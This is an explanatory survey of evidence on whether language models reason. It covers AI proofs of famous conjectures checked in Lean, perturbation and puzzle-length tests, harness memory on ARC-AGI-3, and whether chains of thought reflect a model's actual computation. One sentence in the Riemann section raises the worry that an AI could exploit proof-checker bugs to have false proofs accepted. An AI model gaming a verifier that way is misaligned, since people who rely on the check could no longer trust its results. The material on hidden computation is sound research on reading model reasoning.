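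The experiment should instead use text from before 1905. Einstein rejected absolute time that year, and Hermann Minkowski described spacetime in 1908, so a model trained on physics up to 1915 could have read about both.

Misra connects the claim to experiments in which he and his colleagues measured how closely transformers, the type of network behind most language models, approximate Bayesian inference. In controlled settings the match was very close. Bayesian inference updates the probabilities of a set of hypotheses as evidence comes in, using the rule

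P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*),

where *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is the evidence. If P(*h*) is zero to begin with, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. A reasoner that gives no probability at all to relativity will therefore never come to believe it. This may be the best argument for Misra's limit.

But a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, including the sequence that makes up Einstein's paper. So a new concept is very improbable for the model but not impossible, and training or a long search might make it more probable. The experiments don't show that there is a fixed boundary.

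Under Misra's claim, a model can solve a famous problem if existing concepts are enough, but it can't produce a result that needs a new concept. New mathematics is a more practical test of this than the experiment with old physics. There is far less text from before 1905 than a modern model learns from, so a model trained only on that text might fail just because it had too little data.

### Points one unit apart

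In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid with unit spacing, for example, have 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*¹⁺ᵟ for any fixed δ above zero.

On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could have noticed the pattern by drawing examples.

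Quanta Magazine reports that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model and solved the problem in one shot. When asked whether the model had used anything outside its chain of thought, such as Lean, Bubeck replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Independent mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

This result is hard to explain with the simpler version of approximate retrieval. Most of the model's training text about the problem presumably repeated Erdős's conjecture, so a system that retrieved the nearest familiar text would have been more likely to argue for the conjecture than against it. The result is compatible with Misra's claim, since an arrangement of points is not a new concept.

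### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture was that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. For example, one such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small areas, equals 1 everywhere. Its inverse is also a polynomial map, sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*).

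By July 2026, a counterexample that came from work with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Readers can check this result without trusting the model. They can confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have come from brute force.

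Tao's second observation is more relevant to reasoning. If trying formulas at random would almost certainly have failed, something must have guided the search towards promising ones. We can't tell from the counterexample what guided the search, or how much of the guidance came from people.

### Hundreds of results at once

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results. Torres (2026) relays a report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of them came from a single prompt, which makes it hard to credit human guidance for the successes in general. But some were released without a Lean proof, and people appeared to have understood almost none of the results when Aaronson (2026) wrote *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release.

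One result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, does have a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as finding the best answer. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for many years. She found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". (A code here is a way of writing down information so that a few spot checks can reveal errors.) Specialists would have expected one of two other codes.

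This is the best evidence against Misra. A system limited to recombining existing objects should not have come up with one that an expert found alien. He could fairly reply that the new object is still a code, a concept mathematicians already had, but that reply would make his claim very difficult to test. Nearly every new idea in mathematics is a new example of something more general, so he would have to say in advance what would count as a new conceptual structure.

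The October release raises the selection problem again. If a company tries thousands of problems and publishes only the ones its model solves, outsiders can't tell how often the model fails. Selection makes the model look more reliable than it is, but it doesn't explain how the model produced the published proofs.

Human work can also be close to a model's result. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge had made on related questions, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started (Computational Complexity, 2026). *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed over how to divide the credit between people and the machine.

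### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) gives an accessible version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number *x* above 1 independently had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the expected number by not much more than √*n*. For example, the expected number up to a million is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of about 129, which is well below √1,000,000 = 1,000.

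In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a long-standing result on how many zeros of the zeta function satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, which fits Kambhampati's and Misra's accounts fairly well. An AI later proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. Human experts had worked through that proof by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

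On 20 November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had produced it with Claude and published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He says that he steered Claude towards an analogy with a simpler setting, and that Claude then got well ahead of him, partly in an area where he has little expertise.

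The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

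These checks address the most obvious worry, that Lean itself has flaws. Past bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such problems. But two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Aaronson also noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, whereas several without one had.

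In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have produced it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and the proof relied on Lean and on a library that many people had built over years. Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which used brute force and did not generalise to much else.

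He is right about the human contribution, so the proof is evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can do together. The failed attempt in August suggests that the guidance helped, although the model may also have improved in between. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and legal briefs. Lean can reject a bad step, but it doesn't choose which of the countless valid steps will lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

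Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the choice of problem matters. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. For decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. This largely answers the worry about selection for this one very hard problem, but it does not show how often models fail on others.

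The proof also tests the two theories of what models do. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. The pieces therefore already existed for a model to retrieve, and Misra can say that Claude moved among existing concepts. But most of the work in such a proof is selecting the useful pieces and connecting them without an invalid step. If approximate retrieval includes selecting and connecting the pieces, it is no longer an alternative to reasoning.

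### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of original problems written by mathematicians. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, which has about 50 research-level problems. That score is better evidence of breadth than a proof of any single theorem, because the problems come from many areas and the model didn't choose them.

The benchmark is weaker evidence in other ways. It grades only final answers, and the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew how to solve them. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI has withheld some. The score fits Kambhampati's account, which predicts success where answers are checkable, and Misra's, since none of the problems requires a new conceptual structure.

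### What a new proof leaves open

A model can't have copied the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. This rules out Block's lookup machine and the crudest version of the claim that models repeat their training data. Differences between two models' proofs can also be evidence against copying. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which says that a quantity called the permanent can't be computed with a short sequence of additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's proof gives a weaker lower bound on the length of the sequence. A copy of Anthropic's proof would presumably have given the stronger bound.

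Blind search is not a plausible explanation either. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten reasonable moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than any computer could try.

A correct proof doesn't show how someone found it. Suppose someone tells you that 8,051 = 83 × 97. You can multiply the two numbers to confirm that 8,051 isn't prime, but you can't tell how the person found the factors. They may have used trial and error, dividing 8,051 by each of the first 23 primes until one worked. Or they may have had a small insight, noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

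Similarly, Lean can confirm that every line of the Riemann proof follows from earlier ones, but it can't show whether Claude had a plan, tried thousands of routes that failed, or adapted an argument that someone had used elsewhere. These results are about as strong as evidence of reasoning can be under the outcome criterion, but under the process criterion they only rule out some bad explanations of how the model reached its answers, and several better explanations remain possible.

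The written version of a proof may not help show whether a model reasoned. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In that case, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the argument that people read.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. The Riemann proof falls short of that standard for now. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of AI models, but the guide depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Their complaint about what the result offers mathematicians is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Claude failed to reason, since an argument can be valid and purposeful even if no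 one else can follow it yet.

The most direct evidence about how a model found a proof would be everything it wrote while working on it, including failed attempts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish this. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought for the unit distance problem, but the document is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts prepared with another OpenAI model.

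## Do models still succeed when a problem is altered or made longer?

In a *perturbation test*, researchers take problems that a language model can solve, change the wording, numbers, rules or size, and see whether the model still succeeds. The idea is the same as in Melanie Mitchell's example of a student who has memorised a solution and is lost when the teacher alters the problem.

The result is easy to interpret only if the altered problem is about as hard as the original. If it is harder, even a system that understands the method may do worse. Much of the dispute over these tests is therefore about what else changed when the problem was altered.

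### Changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9 as well as the usual base 10. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

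The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program does | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Placing objects from compass directions | The map is turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

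Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model understood each new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, and GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right. Misunderstanding the instructions therefore explains few of its addition errors. GPT-4 was better at addition in base 8, which is more common than base 9, so familiarity seems to have mattered.

The results suggest that GPT-4 was doing more than reciting. It still judged most arguments correctly when their premises were absurd, which would be difficult for a system that only recognised true-sounding conclusions. Its accuracy at base 9 addition rose to 88.4% when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so GPT-4 could either already add in base 9 or learn to from a few sums, and a fixed store of base 10 answers would allow neither. Wu and colleagues reasonably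 conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that suited the usual rules.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant facts

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They then generated 50 versions of each question with new names and numbers.

They also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $6 + $25 = $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the total to $18.

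In another set of problems, the added clause didn't change the correct answer. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
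|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

On the original questions, 21 of 25 models scored well above their average on the altered versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. They hypothesise that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data.

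The evidence from changed numbers is weak because the original score comes from only 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 100 questions could easily be seven points too high or too low. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The altered questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

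The results with irrelevant clauses are stronger evidence against reasoning, since a fall in accuracy from 95% to 63% is hard to attribute to chance. School problems seldom include useless information, so a model might reasonably assume that the small kiwis don't count. Other mistakes are harder to explain this way. One question gave the current prices of school supplies and mentioned that they had been 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took 10% off and calculated the total from last year's prices. It failed to work out which facts mattered in a problem that needed only a few steps.

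Newer models handle such changes much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Adding distracting material made performance collapse only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models mostly handled new wording and formats.

Altering harder problems affects some models much more than others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the AIME, an American math competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by about half for two open models. Many of the changes affected only the layout of the text. Gemini's accuracy dropped to 65% when the text ran vertically. Layout changes leave the math the same, so much of the loss probably comes from difficulty reading the question.

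Keyboard typos also lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points with thinking turned on, the largest drop among the leading systems tested in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). Typos can remove information that any solver needs, but they would probably lower a person's accuracy less. Even a model that can write Olympiad proofs may depend too much on clean text.

### The Tower of Hanoi

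Making a problem longer is a different kind of test, because the method can stay exactly the same while the amount of work grows. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare.
- **Checker Jumping:** make red and blue checkers in a row change places by sliding and jumping.
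- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then

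M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1,

which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, 10 discs take 1,023 and 15 discs take 32,767. At one move a second, 10 discs would take about 17 minutes and 15 discs more than nine hours.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with versions that did not think before answering. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on moderately hard puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on the hardest ones.

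As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first produced longer reasoning. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to produce less, although most were well within their token limits. Their accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when they were given the algorithm for solving the puzzle. This was the most surprising result, since following an algorithm should be much easier than devising one.

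Gary Marcus welcomed the paper enthusiastically. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve a puzzle that first-semester AI students solve routinely. He noted that Claude got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost none with eight.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author says the model Claude Opus wrote most of it, objected that the tests failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". The models had to write out every move in at most 64,000 tokens. With 15 discs, that limit left fewer than two tokens per move, too few for the three numbers that make up each move, so no model could have passed however well it understood the puzzle.

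This is a good objection to the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain where the collapse began. Eight discs take 255 moves, which leaves about 250 tokens for each move. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that the first wrong move typically came early, around move 40 with eight discs and within the first 100 or so with ten.

The *Comment* also objected that some puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three, so marking a model wrong for failing to solve those versions doesn't measure its reasoning.

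A third objection was that a list of moves is only one way to express a solution. A program of a few lines can describe the recursive method for any number of discs, so a model that can't list 32,767 moves without a mistake may still be able to write a program that prints them. One reader of Marcus's article reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a correct solution and code for eight discs.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one might show only recall. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. They are right that a program for a famous puzzle is poor evidence of reasoning. But if a model may have learned the program in training, failing to write out the puzzle's moves is weak evidence that it doesn't know the method.

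Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of the criticism in their revised paper of November 2025. They removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 discs and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They also tested whether supplying the algorithm helped with Checker Jumping, since models might already have known the Hanoi algorithm too well to benefit from being given it. Supplying it made no meaningful difference there either.

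The researchers also tested whether randomness caused the errors. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances for an unlucky choice. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, its accuracy still collapsed. It solved none of the eight-disc cases, compared with 18.2% under ordinary sampling. The paper's main conclusions did not change.

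### Slips or a missing method

Even without random sampling, errors can accumulate, because a wrong move may be the model's most probable choice. A small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi, since each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has a 0.27% chance of getting each move wrong, it will solve the puzzle 71% of the time with seven discs, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten.

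*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. The researchers always used ten discs and varied how many opening moves they asked for. They also shuffled the discs' labels so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the results fitted a formula in which small random errors build up. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning itself had not failed.

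That seems to be the best explanation for the Tower of Hanoi result, but it doesn't explain the failure on River Crossing. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid sequence only up to about the fourth move. An error rate low enough for 100 correct Hanoi moves would rarely cause a failure so early. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples. The puzzle also requires searching for safe combinations of passengers, whereas a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Either way, the River Crossing result is better evidence of a missing ability than the more famous Tower of Hanoi result.

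Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He told Quanta Magazine, "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He gave no figures but said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

Reruns on models older than GPT-5.5 give some support to the idea that the limit has moved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size without help, and 91% with the researchers' planning method. The researchers say this contradicts the earlier papers. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking on nine adjustable puzzles, reports that such limits remain.

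*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro, a newer model, still did very well on block-stacking puzzles when the researchers disguised them so they no longer seemed to be about blocks. The length of its thinking grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested had cut their thinking short on the hardest puzzles. In its chain of thought, Gemini listed which blocks had to come off before others could move, then dealt with them in order. Its success on the disguised puzzles is stronger evidence of reasoning than the written thinking, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

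### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also pass a test with a rule that would fail if the puzzle changed slightly. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles, to look for such rules. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models from 2025 to state the rule as well as draw the result.

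In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, using the colours' code numbers to break ties. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong result on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 selected the second smallest of the least common colour numbers, which happened to be right. The numbers were arbitrary labels for colours, so recolouring the grid could make this rule fail without changing the puzzle.

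OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Scoring only the grids would not have shown this difference.

The comparison with people is imperfect because people saw pictures, while the models received tables of numbers, which makes rules about numbers more likely. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. An unintended rule can still take reasoning to find, and the researchers do not call such rules incorrect. They show that the models often missed the general idea that a person would notice, and so might fail on the next puzzle that used it.

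When the models received images, accuracy instead understated how well they understood the puzzles. o3 drew 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini drew 5.8% correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. When the models stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, they had trouble reading the image or carrying out the rule.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles and tested each rule on ten grids instead of the usual two or three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tried, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen had either fully grasped or completely missed each rule, it would have got all ten right on about 63% of the puzzles. If it had had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, it would have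 done so on only about 1%. Its actual result was between these two figures, so it probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly reliable one for many others.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activity even when their rules and scenes were very different. The models had evidently learned something more general than individual puzzles. But the similarities in activity matched less closely the ideas the designers had in mind, such as inside and outside.

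### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions. A player has to explore each game to work out how it behaves and what the goal is, then reach that goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than just counting the games it completes.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same figure, but also a score of 62.7% in the standard harness. The scores differ because the two harnesses handle the model's earlier work differently.

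In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long history instead of dropping it. Changing the amount of reasoning had far less effect in the Provider Adapter than in the standard harness, as the table shows.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
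|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping its reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

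A chess player who forgot all their plans after each move and had only a short note to go by would play badly, even though they could work out good moves. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% measures a similar handicap, as well as how well the model chooses what to write down, which is a useful skill in itself. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage with notes alone, and it now reports both scores.

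TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. That comparison was unfair to Sol, but the headline goes too far. The Provider Adapter returns the model's own earlier work and doesn't explain the games or choose the moves, so the model deserves the credit for what it does with that work. By contrast, ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where the model could write and run its own software, and ARC Prize rightly credits those results to the model and its tools together.

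With its memory intact, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn new rules. However, the games are small and predictable, and ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence.

### What a failure shows

People also fail at long mechanical tasks. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 small multiplications and many additions, and most people who know the method would make a mistake. That wouldn't mean they can't multiply. Marcus acknowledges that many people go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but answers that we invented computers to do such things reliably, and that we should expect more of a model with gigabytes of memory. He is right that reliability matters when we decide which systems to trust with important work, but a system can reason without being reliable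 enough for that work.

Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on Apple's paper, told Marcus that its argument did not depend on people having no limits. He put more weight on the models' failure to do better when given the algorithm. But we should expect that failure if the models already knew the method and were making mistakes in carrying it out, just as another explanation of how to multiply won't help someone who makes a copying error in a long multiplication.

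*LEAD* (2026) shows one way to test whether some constraint is hiding a model's competence. It gives a model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and asks for each move and the resulting position. A checker can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but lost track of the discs. The paper also tries giving the model one position at a time, so that it doesn't have to work from a long history.

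By this standard, GPT-4 and Astra had abilities that their first tests didn't reveal. GPT-4's errors in base 9 mostly disappeared after it saw a few examples, and Astra's errors on ARC-AGI-3 almost vanished when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But neither length nor a lack of memory explains why o1-preview used last year's prices, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the rules a few moves into River Crossing. Those look like real failures of reasoning, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only new tests can show whether the models of late 2026 fail in the same way.

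## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adding the two to get 408. We can check whether each line is true by reading it, but not whether the model needed to write anything to get the answer, or whether the answer depended on those lines. To test whether the answer depended on them, we could change 68 to 78 and let the model carry on. If it answers 418, it was using that line. If it still answers 408, it either found the product some other way or noticed the mistake.

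Experiments since 2023 show that a language model only sometimes follows the working it writes out, even when writing it out improves its answers.

### Dots in place of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a model a list of digit strings and asked whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because the first digits add up to 10 and so do the second digits. With lists of twelve three-digit strings, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, while a model that first produced a row of dots was always right.

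Dots can help because the network does a fixed amount of computation at each token, so each dot adds more computation, and later tokens can use the results. In this task, one dot can hold the sum of one pair of strings, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes it. The model can handle all the pairs at once without writing down any of the sums.

This model had only 34 million parameters, which was tiny even in 2024. It learned to use the dots when half of its training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs, but not when it was trained on dots alone or on chains in which each step depended on the one before. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had also concluded that extra computation alone did not seem to explain why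 chains of thought help.

Some larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that the researchers stopped from thinking in words, rose from 31% to 46%. The gains were smaller on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose from 21% to 24%.

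So a model can do better after producing more text even if the text means nothing. But meaningless text such as dots helps only with work the model can do in parallel. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is different, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. According to the theory Pfau and colleagues describe, written steps let a transformer solve problems of this kind at any length, while dots do not. A long proof probably involves a lot of similar work, so a model is unlikely to be able to replace the proof's whole chain of thought with dots.

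### Steps inside the network

Brauer and colleagues could recover much of the computation from the network's internal activity, even though a reader learns nothing from the row of dots. They translated the activity at each dot into the tokens it most favoured. When a model had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number typically appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the total didn't, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

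An automatic method without access to the correct values recovered the hidden numbers and names 82–94% of the time across four kinds of task. Copying the activity at the dots from one system of equations into another changed the answer 35% of the time, but produced exactly the other problem's answer only 6% of the time. The model was evidently using what it had stored at the dots, but the copied activity did not fully control the answer.

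When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in words, each value appeared in its internal activity just before the model wrote it down. On this task, at least, the model wrote out the steps as it computed them.

Models can also take a few steps without any extra tokens. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University asked models for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". A model must first recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder, then who his mother is. The researchers could usually find Stevie Wonder's name inside the network after the first step. The second step failed when the name appeared in too late a layer, because too few layers remained to look up his mother. According to Brauer and colleagues, moving the late information back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers in one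 such study.

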